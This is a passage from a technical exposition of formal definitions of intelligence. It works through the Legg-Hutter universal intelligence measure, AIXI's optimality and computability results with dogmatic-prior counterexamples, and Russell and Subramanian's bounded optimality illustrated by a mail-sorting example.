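The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to this measure because the weights aren't uniform, but the advantage of a good method may still be small. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) puts the same kind of weights on search problems and proves that some algorithms then beat others, though none can find the best point much faster than random search.

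Legg's row of buttons, exactly one of which gives a reward, suggests why. With a million buttons, each possible position of the rewarding button has a weight of at least about a millionth of some constant, so together the positions have at least that constant weight. This minimum is the same for a billion buttons, and any search still has to try about half of them on average. The expected search time therefore grows in proportion to the number of buttons, even with a preference for simplicity.

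### What the weights do to the score

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10. Their weights are $1/8$, $1/32$ and $1/1024$. A specialist earns 1 in the first and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist earns 0.7 in all three.

| Complexities of the three environments | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 10 | 0.125 | 0.110 |
| 5, 3, 10 | 0.031 | 0.110 |

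The specialist wins in the first row, even though the measure is supposed to reward generality, because the simplest environment has about 80 percent of the total weight. An agent gains more by improving from 0.70 to 0.71 in the first environment, which adds 0.00125, than by going from complete failure to a perfect score in the third.

With infinitely many environments the imbalance is less stark, since there are far more complex environments than simple ones. But the weights still have a finite sum, so some finite list of environments accounts for 99 percent of the total weight. An agent that does well on that list has a high score however badly it does in all the others. The list may be very long, and an agent that masters it probably has abilities that help in other environments, but this is an assumption about agents that the formula doesn't guarantee.

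Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, prove that, under weak technical conditions, any measure that averages performance over environments equals, up to a constant factor, performance in one particular environment. In the example, that environment starts by choosing one of the three at random, with probabilities of about 0.795, 0.199 and 0.006, and then behaves like it. The specialist's expected reward there is 0.795 and the generalist's is 0.7, which are their earlier scores divided by the total weight. Such a measure of general ability is therefore also a measure of skill in a single environment, and the choice of weights determines which one.

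The second row of the table shows how using another reference machine might change the scores. If the second environment has the shorter program on that machine, the first two complexities swap. The specialist's score falls by three quarters, and the ranking reverses. Changing machines alters each complexity by at most a constant number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about a million.

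Legg and Hutter accept this problem. They suggest using only simple reference machines and expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents, which do well in many kinds of environment. The generalist in the example fits this expectation by scoring the same on both machines, but only because it earns exactly 0.7 in every environment, which no real agent does. The choice of machine also matters for AIXI, since Leike and Hutter proved that a bad one can make AIXI behave badly.

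Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because $K$ is not computable. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it contains no computable regularity, and no finite set of checks can establish that. If they defined randomness as passing some fixed set of checks, anyone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. The reply justifies keeping the definition, but any practical score is still only an estimate, and its error is generally unknown.

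The measure doesn't take computation into account either. Two programs that compute the same policy get the same score, even if one answers in a millisecond and the other needs a billion years. Several other definitions of intelligence, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil's, do include limited resources. Legg and Hutter reject such conditions, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain is smaller. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. By the same reasoning, Legg and Hutter count such a machine as intelligent if it works in a wide range of environments.

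The rat example shows that efficiency and intelligence are different things in ordinary speech, but it doesn't show that time can be left out, because a rat that took a year over each decision wouldn't solve a person's problems. In the formal model, the environment waits for the agent's next action, so slowness never reduces the agent's reward.

### Turning the definition into a test

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimate the score by sampling. They generate a program by choosing its symbols at random until an end marker appears, run it as an environment, and record the agent's reward. Each extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so short programs come up more often. Because this already weights the environments, the estimate is the average reward over all the samples, and there is no need to calculate any program's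 complexity. In the C-test, an earlier test based on letter sequences, that calculation meant running more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program.

Legg and Veness use a reference machine that runs BF, a programming language with eight instructions, and they add a ninth that writes a random symbol. The agent's actions go on the program's input tape. The first symbol of the output is the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next is the observation. Since no method can detect every program that runs forever, they discard any program that exceeds 1,000 computation steps in a single cycle. They run each remaining program twice, once with the rewards as they are and once with the signs reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

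They tested six kinds of agent, mostly on 10,000 sampled programs. When each trial lasted 100,000 cycles, the agents came out in this order, from lowest to highest:

1. *Random* chooses every action at random.
2. *Freq* tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations.
3. *Q(0)* is a standard learning method that estimates the long-run value of each action.
4. *Q(λ)* also passes each reward back to earlier actions.
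5. *HLQ(λ)* adjusts its own learning rate as well.
6. *MC-AIXI*, an approximation to AIXI, learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

Legg and Veness had expected this order. In shorter trials MC-AIXI ranked lower, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn, but the other agents stayed in the same order. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations per decision consistently raised its score. Basing its model's predictions on more of the history also helped, up to a depth of about eight, after which the scores seemed to level off.

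The order also stayed the same when the number of symbols, the layout of the tape and the computation limit changed. These are small variations on one machine, and Legg and Veness describe their result as a single data point on whether a natural reference machine gives sensible scores. The preference for simple environments also showed in the sample, where almost 40 percent of the programs had ten symbols or fewer. Programs with fewer than five symbols were not very interesting, while many with about 30 or more were too intricate for the two researchers to understand. An agent's score therefore combines results on near-trivial tasks with results on tasks that a person might find baffling.

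Testing an agent on a fixed sample of environments is inefficient when the tester knows nothing about the agent, because a weak agent fails most of them and a strong one passes them all, and the tester learns little either way. *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, 2010) proposes an "anytime" test to avoid this. It starts with very simple environments and short trials. If the agent earns a positive average reward, the next environment is more complex, and if it earns a negative one, the next is simpler. The trials get longer as the test goes on. The tester can stop at any time and get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test has run.

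Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also change parts of the definition. Their complexity measure includes running time, which makes it computable. They choose environments in which random behaviour earns zero on average and the agent's actions never stop affecting its rewards. The second condition excludes the traps discussed earlier, where one mistake would make the rest of the trial uninformative. Because the test runs in real time, a slow agent completes fewer interactions before the tester ends it.

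In a later trial, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and others gave people and a basic Q-learning program the same small environments, with three, six or nine states. Legg and Veness report that the people did no better than the program, and suspect that the environments followed simple random patterns, which suit such a program better than they suit people. If they are right, the result reflects the choice of environments more than the relative intelligence of people and Q-learning.

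### Skill relative to knowledge and experience

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six leading definitions and finds that none is widely accepted. One equates intelligence with optimising rewards, as Legg and Hutter do, and another with efficient learning. François Chollet developed the second idea in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a given task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. He instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge and its experience.

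Leaving out some factors, a task's contribution to the score is

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}.$$

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples don't supply. Prior knowledge is the share the system had from the start, and experience is the share it received while learning. Suppose two programs reach the same skill at a task of difficulty 0.4. One began with prior knowledge of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.1, so its ratio of difficulty to prior knowledge plus experience is 2. The other began with 0.5 and needed 0.3, so its ratio is 0.5. The first program scores four times as high on Chollet's measure. The second might score higher on Legg and Hutter's, because an agent that already knows most of the solution starts earning rewards sooner.

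Chollet's measure avoids rewarding built-in answers, but he defines all three of its quantities with Kolmogorov complexity, so they are uncomputable too. Someone also still has to choose the tasks and their weights. Chollet chooses tasks that matter to people, so he gives up the claim to measure intelligence independently of any species.

His practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule and the solver applies it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge, such as counting and the idea of an object, so that people and programs start with similar knowledge. In the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, the solver must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive games, all of which people can solve.

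A score on these tests measures skill on a particular set of tasks. The denominator of Chollet's formula also requires a measure of the relevant knowledge the system had beforehand, so the score is not the quantity he defined. It is also not an estimate of $\Upsilon$, because people designed the tasks rather than drawing them from the universal prior.

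## AIXI, the optimal agent with unlimited computation

AIXI is the agent that maximises average value over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. It therefore has the highest possible universal intelligence, apart from small differences in the environment class and the discounting. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) presents AIXI as a definition of the problem that artificial intelligence should solve. With unlimited computing power, a program could play perfect chess by searching every line of play, but that power alone wouldn't tell us how to make it drive a car, because nobody has stated that problem exactly.

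### The definition in three steps

If the designer knew the true environment $\mu$, the best policy would simply be the one with the highest value in $\mu$. AIXI replaces the unknown $\mu$ with a mixture $\xi$ of all the candidates:

$$\xi(o_1r_1\dots o_tr_t\mid a_1\dots a_t)=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu\,\nu(o_1r_1\dots o_tr_t\mid a_1\dots a_t),\qquad w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

The mixture behaves like an environment chosen at random according to the weights. Hutter's class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. It is slightly wider than the class of computable environments so that a program can list it. Some of these environments may stop producing observations.

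The second step is to update the weights by Bayes' rule, using the history $h$. The weight of $\nu$ becomes $w_\nu\,\nu(h)/\xi(h)$, where $\nu(h)$ is the probability that $\nu$ assigns to the observations and rewards in $h$, given the actions. If an environment assigned probability zero to something that has happened, its weight drops to zero.

The third step is planning. For an agent that lives for $m$ steps, Hutter combines all three steps in one formula for the action at step $t$:

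$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_tr_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{o_{t+1}r_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\left(r_t+\dots+r_m\right)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each $q$ is a program for a deterministic environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The last sum includes only programs that reproduce the whole history so far and one possible continuation, so it both forms the mixture and updates it on the history. A random environment corresponds to many programs, one for each possible sequence of random outcomes. The bracket adds up the rewards in that continuation. Each remaining sum averages over what the agent might observe next, and each "max" picks the best action given what the agent has observed by then. "Arg max" means that the agent takes the action with the largest result. With an infinite future, discounted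 rewards replace the plain total.

### One decision

Suppose there are two levers and only two candidate environments, $A$ and $B$. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever always gives 0 in $A$ and 1 in $B$. If the programs for $A$ and $B$ are 2 and 4 bits long, their weights are $1/4$ and $1/16$, which normalize to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

With five steps remaining, an agent that always pulls the left lever earns 2.5. If it tries the right lever first, it earns 1 with probability 0.2, concludes that it is in $B$, and keeps pulling the right lever for a total of 5. With probability 0.8 it earns nothing, concludes that it is in $A$, and earns 2 from the left lever in the remaining four steps. The average is $0.2\times5+0.8\times2=2.6$, more than 2.5, so AIXI tries the right lever first.

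The formula alternates between maximising and averaging because the agent can react to what it sees. If it had to fix all five actions in advance, one pull of the right lever followed by four of the left would be worth only $0.2+2=2.2$, and it would do better to stay with the left lever. A shorter lifetime can also make exploring not worthwhile. With three steps, trying the right lever is worth 1.4 and ignoring it is worth 1.5. AIXI explores whenever a plan that includes exploration has the highest expected reward, so it has no separate rule for exploring.

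### What the theorems guarantee

AIXI's predictions improve quickly. In a deterministic environment $\mu$ of complexity $K(\mu)$, the mixture always gives the actual history a probability of at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$, because $\mu$ is one of its components. Each time a response arrives that the mixture had given a probability of one half or less, the probability of the history falls by at least half. If the complexity is 100 bits, this can happen at most 100 times, even if the agent runs forever. For random environments, Hutter states that the squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones have a finite expected sum. The argument works for any sequence of actions, but it covers only the responses to actions the agent takes. AIXI therefore learns the value of its own policy but may never learn the value of others.

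AIXI is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments, and every environment has a positive weight. Such a policy would therefore have a higher value in the mixture than AIXI, which by definition maximises that value.

Hutter also proves a result about the long run for a Bayesian agent whose mixture covers only some class of environments. Suppose that, as the lifetime grows, the average reward per step of some policy $\pi$ approaches the optimum in every environment of the class. The Bayesian agent's average reward then does so too. Write $\pi_\xi$ for the Bayesian agent, and let the values be average rewards over the lifetime. Because $\pi_\xi$ maximises the weighted average,

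$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\left(V^*_\nu-V^{\pi_\xi}_\nu\right)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w_\nu\left(V^*_\nu-V^{\pi}_\nu\right).$$

The right side goes to zero by assumption. No term on the left is negative, so each must also go to zero. Hutter lists bandits, ergodic MDPs, repeated games and prediction problems among the suitable classes.

The theorem assumes that a single policy succeeds in every environment in the class. AIXI's class violates this assumption because it includes pairs of environments in which the first action determines all later rewards, and the action that is good in one is bad in the other. Hutter argues that an agent can't be blamed for failing where no policy can succeed. But the theorem doesn't show that AIXI succeeds even in every bandit, because AIXI uses a mixture over all environments, not just bandits.

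### Why AIXI can stop exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard of asymptotic optimality, which requires the average gap between the agent's value and the optimal value to go to zero. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010. Orseau's main idea was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. No Bayesian agent with a fixed prior meets the standard in all computable environments.

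The two levers show how this can happen. Replace $B$ with environments $B_1,B_2,B_3,\dots$, where the right lever in $B_n$ gives no reward until the $n$th pull and a reward of 1 from then on. Give $A$ a probability of $1/2$ and $B_n$ a probability of $2^{-n-1}$, and let $\gamma=0.9$. Pulling the left lever forever is worth 5. If the next pull of the right lever gives a reward with probability $p$, trying it once more is worth $10p+4.5(1-p)$, which exceeds 5 only if $p$ is above $1/11$.

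| Pull of the right lever | Probability that it pays, after earlier failures | Value of trying it once more |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/4 | 5.88 |
| Second | 1/6 | 5.42 |
| Third | 1/10 | 5.05 |
| Fourth | 1/18 | 4.81 |

The agent makes three attempts and then stops. From then on it sees only the left lever's reward of 0.5, which is equally probable in every remaining environment, so its beliefs never change and it never tries again. If the true environment is $B_4$, it stops one pull too early and earns half the available reward forever, even though it predicts its own future perfectly.

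Giving up is the right decision by the agent's own beliefs, and $B_4$ was improbable from the start, so the example doesn't contradict AIXI's optimality on average. It shows that an agent can be optimal on average and still suffer a permanent loss in a particular environment. In some classes of environments, a growing horizon helps because it makes a discovery worth more. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), the Bayesian agent for ergodic MDPs is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows without limit.

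### Dogmatic priors

Because AIXI does not explore enough, it also keeps any bias in its prior. The universal prior depends on the reference machine, a dependence Hutter treated as slight in his 2003 paper. Changing the machine adds only a constant number of prediction errors, but Leike and Hutter prove that no similar bound holds for AIXI.

Their construction starts from any computable policy $\pi$, however bad. They define an environment $\nu$ that responds exactly as the ordinary mixture $\xi$ does while the agent follows $\pi$, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. They then form a new mixture:

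$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This mixture still gives every environment a positive weight, so it is universal. But an agent that uses it follows $\pi$ as long as the expected future reward of $\pi$ under $\xi$ is more than $\varepsilon$, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Take $\varepsilon=0.01$, so that $\nu$ has probability $100/101$ and $\xi$ has probability $1/101$. Suppose $\pi$ has an expected value of 0.02 in the ordinary mixture $\xi$. Following $\pi$ is then also worth 0.02 in $\nu$, since the two are identical for an agent that follows $\pi$. Deviating earns nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so it is worth at most $1/101$, or about 0.0099, and the agent follows $\pi$. No later observation can weaken its belief that deviating will be punished, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions about everything it sees while it follows $\pi$. *Nonparametric General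 Reinforcement Learning* extends the construction to classes that don't contain the mixture, by adding a copy of each environment that punishes deviation and giving the copy much more weight.

With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can stay forever on a bandit arm that gives almost no reward. In a game that rewards each correctly predicted bit, a policy that gets only every third bit right has an average reward of $1/3$. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for that policy does worse than random guessing, which averages $1/2$. Leike and Hutter note that an agent that maximizes only its next reward predicts well whatever its prior, because the threat of later punishment has no effect on it.

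Requiring that the reference machine and some ordinary machine can imitate each other with short programs is a weak way to exclude dogmatic priors. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, Leike and Hutter's machine needs at most seven extra bits to run ordinary programs, and an ordinary machine can imitate theirs with a short program if $\pi$ is simple. The requirement also doesn't specify which machine counts as ordinary.

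Leike and Hutter construct a second bad prior for agents with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. The machine that defines it reads $m$ random bits at the start of each program and uses them to decide which of the agent's actions to reverse. The actions that reach the environment are then random whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal. This prior is easier to dismiss because its shortest program must be more than $m$ bits long.

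Leike and Hutter regard both machines as unnatural. Their theorems show that no guarantee of good behaviour can cover every universal prior, but they do not show that AIXI would behave this badly with an ordinary one. Orseau's result is broader because it applies to every fixed prior.

### What this does to the intelligence measure

The universal intelligence of a policy equals its value in the mixture, so it depends on the reference machine, just as AIXI does. AIXI gets the highest score when it uses the same machine as the test. But some computable policies score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate such a policy. An AIXI built on one machine can therefore score close to the minimum on a test based on another.

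The test can be biased while AIXI itself stays the same. Suppose nearly all the weight goes to an environment that gives reward 0 forever after AIXI's first action and reward 1 forever after any other first action. AIXI then scores close to 0, and every policy with a different first action scores close to 1. Similarly, for any computable policy, some choice of universal machine gives it nearly the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter point out that this includes the policy of doing nothing.

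Even on a fixed machine, an agent can score high without using AIXI's methods. With $\gamma=0.9$, less than 1 percent of the total weight lies beyond step 44, so an agent that looks up AIXI's actions for the first 44 steps in a table comes within 0.01 of AIXI's score. With two possible observations and two possible rewards, the table would have about $10^{26}$ rows, and although it exists as a mathematical object, nobody has a way to fill it in.

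AIXI is Pareto optimal, but this does not distinguish it from other policies, because Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose that some policy $\pi'$ did at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. Consider an environment that first replays the observations and rewards of that history, whatever the agent does. It then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s next action and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment $\pi$ does better than $\pi'$, which contradicts the assumption.

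The environment in the proof is computable even if $\pi$ isn't, because its program only needs to store one finite history and one action. The result depends on the class being large enough to contain such an environment for every policy. Each of these environments needs only finitely many states, so every policy is also Pareto optimal in the class of finite POMDPs.

None of these results undermines AIXI's accurate prediction along its own history, which holds for every universal prior. AIXI also remains optimal on average, but only relative to the prior it uses. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. To remedy its insufficient exploration, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests adding Thompson sampling, and Leike and Hutter mention BayesExp, which meets the weak standard on any reference machine. Both remedies bring back the risks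 of thorough exploration.

### How uncomputable AIXI is

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that AIXI is not computable for any choice of universal machine. They adapt the environment that defeats any computable policy. Their environment gives reward 0 until the agent departs from what AIXI would do, and reward 1 forever after. If AIXI were computable, this environment would have some positive weight $w$ in the mixture. AIXI would learn to predict rewards of 0 for itself, and its expected value would eventually fall below $w$. But deviating would have value at least $w$, so AIXI would deviate, which contradicts the definition of the environment.

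Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. A problem is limit computable if a program can keep producing guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when they have settled. One example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. A second program can run the given one, starting with the guess "it never stops" and changing that guess if the given program stops. The final guess is always right, but an observer who sees "it never stops" can't know whether the guess will change.

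Limit-computable problems are exactly those that a program could solve if it had a device that answered every halting question. Call this level 2, with computable problems at level 1. At level 3, the device also answers halting questions about programs that use the level 2 device, and each further level adds a stronger device in the same way. An ordinary program can't approach answers above level 2, even with unlimited time. Leike and Hutter prove that these levels are sufficient:

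| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within a fixed margin of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never ends | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with an infinite future, original definition | 4 | 3 |
| AIXI with an infinite future, revised definition | 3 | 2 |

The two columns differ because of ties between actions. When two actions have exactly the same value, a program's estimates of these values may converge to the same number while repeatedly switching order, so its choice of action may never settle. Either action would do, but finding out that they are tied is hard. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids the problem, and the margin can shrink towards zero over time.

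The revised definition deals with environments that may end. The original counts a plan's rewards only in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action earns 1 and ends the environment, while another earns 0.01 and leads to an endless future without further reward. Under the original definition, the agent chooses the second action. It must also work out which futures never end, which makes the problem one level harder in the arithmetical hierarchy. Leike and Hutter instead count every reward when it arrives, which gives the first action its full value and makes a near-optimal AIXI limit computable.

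They argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because otherwise no program could approach it and it would be useless as a guide to practice. The revised AIXI is limit computable. An engineer could in principle stop a program that approximates it at any time and use the current answer, but would have no general way to know how far that answer was from the right one. Hutter's AIXI*tl* is a different compromise that sets explicit limits on time and program length.

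### The case for AIXI as an upper limit

AIXI's defenders use it as an upper limit when reasoning about machine intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter, Legg and Orseau co-wrote, argues that extrapolating from present systems may mislead us about much more capable ones, whereas AIXI sets a limit that no system can exceed. The claim is only that no agent can earn a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior, not that AIXI does best in every environment. If a Turing machine can simulate every physical process, the class of environments AIXI considers includes every environment that could physically exist.

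The limit applies to learning as well as reward. Averaged over computable environments, Solomonoff's method makes the fewest prediction errors, so it is the most data-efficient predictor. Genewein and colleagues, citing the 2024 textbook by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt, write that such limits can be stated exactly in the theory. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine. They also suggest that training a large model to predict huge amounts of varied text is a limited approximation to universal prediction, to which a designer could add planning. They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and concede that AIXI theory hasn't been the main driver of modern AI.

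Hutter defended AIXI in 2003 as optimal by construction. In a bandit problem, statisticians commonly put a uniform prior on each arm's unknown chance of paying and call the policy with the highest expected reward optimal, without requiring proof that it succeeds for every possible set of chances. AIXI also maximizes expected reward, but under a prior based on simplicity. This is a fair reply to the complaint that AIXI fails in some environments, since every policy does. But the defense depends entirely on the prior being reasonable, and the dogmatic examples show that a prior can be universal without being reasonable.

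Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest collecting as much varied data as possible to reduce its influence. Such data would help the agent with two levers if it included a hint that the fourth pull brings a reward, but it wouldn't help against a dogmatic prior, because the threatening environment predicts the same data as the ordinary mixture as long as the agent obeys.

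The upper limit applies to an agent's average score under the prior, so another agent can do better in a particular environment. In $B_4$, a stubborn agent that always makes a fourth attempt earns more in the long run than the Bayesian agent, despite its lower average score. Genewein and colleagues mention the related criticism that an average over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for systems that have to work in this one. They reply that narrowing the class would require strong assumptions about the world. They also acknowledge as a shortcoming that AIXI, being uncomputable, lies outside the class of environments it can consider.

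## Agents as programs that need time to compute

In the models so far, the environment pauses while the agent computes, so the time a decision takes doesn't affect the agent's reward. In a real-time environment, the value of an action depends on when the agent takes it. For example, a tournament chess player has a clock, and a program that searches every line of play to the end would lose on time before making its first move.

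Suppose a machine sorts letters by reading the address with a neural network. If the network runs for $t$ seconds, it reads the address correctly with probability $1-e^{-0.9t}$. The machine scores 1 for each correctly sorted letter and loses a fixed amount for each second of delay.

| Running time | Accuracy | Net value if a second costs 0.05 | Net value if a second costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.593 | 0.543 | 0.393 |
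| 2 seconds | 0.835 | 0.735 | 0.435 |
| 3 seconds | 0.933 | 0.783 | 0.333 |
| 4 seconds | 0.973 | 0.773 | 0.173 |
| 5 seconds | 0.989 | 0.739 | −0.011 |

The best network takes three seconds when the penalty for delay is small and two when it is large. The five-second network is the most accurate but is not the best choice in either case, and with the larger penalty it is worse than leaving the letter unread.

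### Functions, programs and machines

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) brings time into the model by separating an agent's behavior from the program that produces it. The agent function describes the behavior by assigning an action to every sequence of observations at every tick of a clock. It is a deterministic policy, and one of its actions is to do nothing, which the agent does while its program is still calculating.

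A machine $M$ runs a program $l$ one tick at a time, and each tick is long enough for only a finite number of instructions. From the program's internal state and the latest observation, the machine produces a new internal state and an action. Running $l$ on $M$ therefore yields one agent function, $\text{Agent}(l,M)$. Its action at a given tick may respond to something the agent observed many ticks earlier. If $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that $M$ can run, the feasible agent functions are

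$$\text{Feasible}(M)=\{\,\text{Agent}(l,M) : l\in\mathcal{L}_M\,\}.$$

A computable function is feasible only if a program can produce the right output at the right time step, not just eventually. Perfect chess is computable because the game is finite, but Russell and Subramanian maintain that no program can play it on a personal computer under tournament rules.

Let $V(f)$ be the expected score of an agent function $f$ over the environments the designer has in mind. Perfect rationality and bounded optimality are then the solutions to two different problems:

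$$f_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{f}V(f),\qquad l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(\text{Agent}(l,M)).$$

The first maximum ranges over all agent functions, whether or not the machine can implement them, so $f_{\text{opt}}$ often lies outside $\text{Feasible}(M)$. The second ranges only over programs that the machine can run. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Since any finite set has a best member, a bounded-optimal chess program exists for that computer, although nobody knows which program it is.

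This existence result needs only a finite set of programs and a score for each. A program affects its score only through its actions, so the definition doesn't cover environments that read or run the agent's program. The hard part is finding $l_{\text{opt}}$ and proving it optimal.

### The regress of reasoning about reasoning

Artificial intelligence researchers have often aimed for a different ideal, which Russell and Subramanian call calculative rationality. An agent with this property eventually returns the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A calculatively rational chess program finds the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long.

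A natural remedy is to choose the best computation as well as the best action. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed maximising expected utility while accounting for the time and other resources that deliberation uses. An agent that met this standard, now called metalevel rationality, would do the most useful calculations it had time for in each decision and then act on the result.

But choosing the calculations also takes time. Suppose a chess program can examine only 10 of 30 positions before it has to move. There are about 30 million ways to pick those 10, so comparing them all would take far more work than examining all 30. The program could compare only some of the selections, but deciding which ones would take time too. Each level of reasoning seems to need another above it to decide how long to spend, which leads to a regress.

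Bounded optimality avoids the regress by optimising the program instead of each decision. The best program may use crude rules for what to think about, such as a fixed limit on how many moves to look ahead, and these may be far from ideal in a particular position. The program is still bounded-optimal if no other program for the machine has a higher expected score, where the score accounts for the time spent applying such rules.

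The designer still has to find this program, which may be much harder than any decision the agent will face. But the designer can do this before the agent starts running, and only has to do it once for all the agent's later decisions. The regress returns if the agent has to redesign itself while it acts.

The economist Herbert Simon had earlier studied agents that stop deliberating once a solution reaches a preset level of quality. For some problems the best level can be calculated, but Russell and Subramanian object that this leaves the rest of the agent's design fixed.

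### Sorting mail against a deadline

Russell and Subramanian prove that particular programs are bounded-optimal by restricting the programs to sequences of ready-made decision procedures. For the mail sorter, the procedures are neural networks of different sizes. Procedure $i$ runs for time $t_i$ and gives an answer of expected quality $q_i$. The machine runs the procedures in order and acts on the best answer it has when time runs out. Each letter is a separate episode, so the program with the highest expected score on one letter is also the best for the whole job.

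If the deadline is known, the best program is the single most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If every second has a fixed cost $c$, it is the single procedure with the highest $q_i-ct_i$, as in the table above. A sequence of procedures becomes useful when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and a signal announces its arrival. The machine must then deal with the current letter at once, and scores 0 if it has no answer. With the same accuracies as before, some possible programs have these values:

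| Networks, in order | Finishing times | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 4-second | 4 | 0.584 |
| 2-second | 2 | 0.668 |
| 1-second, 2-second | 1, 3 | 0.703 |
| 1-second, 4-second | 1, 5 | 0.724 |
| 1-second, 2-second, 4-second | 1, 3, 7 | 0.744 |

The quick network supplies an answer to fall back on, and the slower ones improve it if there is time.

The best sequence can always run its procedures in order of increasing quality. If a worse procedure follows a better one, deleting the worse one loses nothing, because the machine already has a better answer and will reach the later procedures sooner. With 40 networks, this still leaves $2^{40}$ sequences to consider, about a trillion.

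An algorithm can avoid checking them one by one, because the benefit of adding a procedure depends on very little. If a sequence ends with procedure $k$, adding procedure $i$ so that it finishes at time $t$ raises the expected score by

$$(q_i-q_k)\times P(\text{deadline after } t).$$

For example, adding the four-second network to the first two gains $(0.973-0.835)\times0.3\approx0.041$, which raises 0.703 to 0.744. The earlier part of the sequence doesn't appear in the formula, so the algorithm keeps only the best sequence for each combination of last procedure and finishing time, and builds longer sequences from these. Russell and Subramanian prove that it finds an optimal sequence in a number of steps proportional to $n^2L$, where $n$ is the number of procedures and $L$ is their total running time. For 40 networks that take from 1 to 40 seconds, $n^2L$ is about 1.3 million.

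They simulated a sorter with 40 such networks and varied the rate at which letters arrived. The best sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence was about 7 percent better on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable.

The algorithm needs each network's accuracy as an input, which the designer may have to learn from examples. If each learned network is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within $\varepsilon_q$ of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most $\varepsilon+2\varepsilon_q$. The second error counts twice because the designer may underrate the best sequence and overrate the one chosen instead. With errors of 0.01 and 0.02, the shortfall is at most 0.05.

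These programs are optimal only among sequences of the given procedures. A better program might let the slow network reuse the quick one's work, but the theorem doesn't cover such programs. It also assumes that a hasty decision on one letter has no effect on the next. Russell and Subramanian present the sorter as a very simple case and expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve with a wider choice of programs.

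### Unknown deadlines and a faster machine

A small change in the machine can change which program is strictly optimal. Computer scientists have a similar problem when comparing ordinary algorithms, and they usually handle it by ignoring constant factors in running time. Asymptotic bounded optimality likewise ignores constant factors in the machine's speed.

Let $V^*(l,M,n)$ be the lowest value that program $l$ obtains on machine $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$, where $n$ might be the number of cities on a delivery route. Let $kM$ be the same machine running $k$ times faster. The program $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every program $l'$ and every $n>n_0$,

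$$V^*(l,kM,n)\;\ge\;V^*(l',M,n).$$

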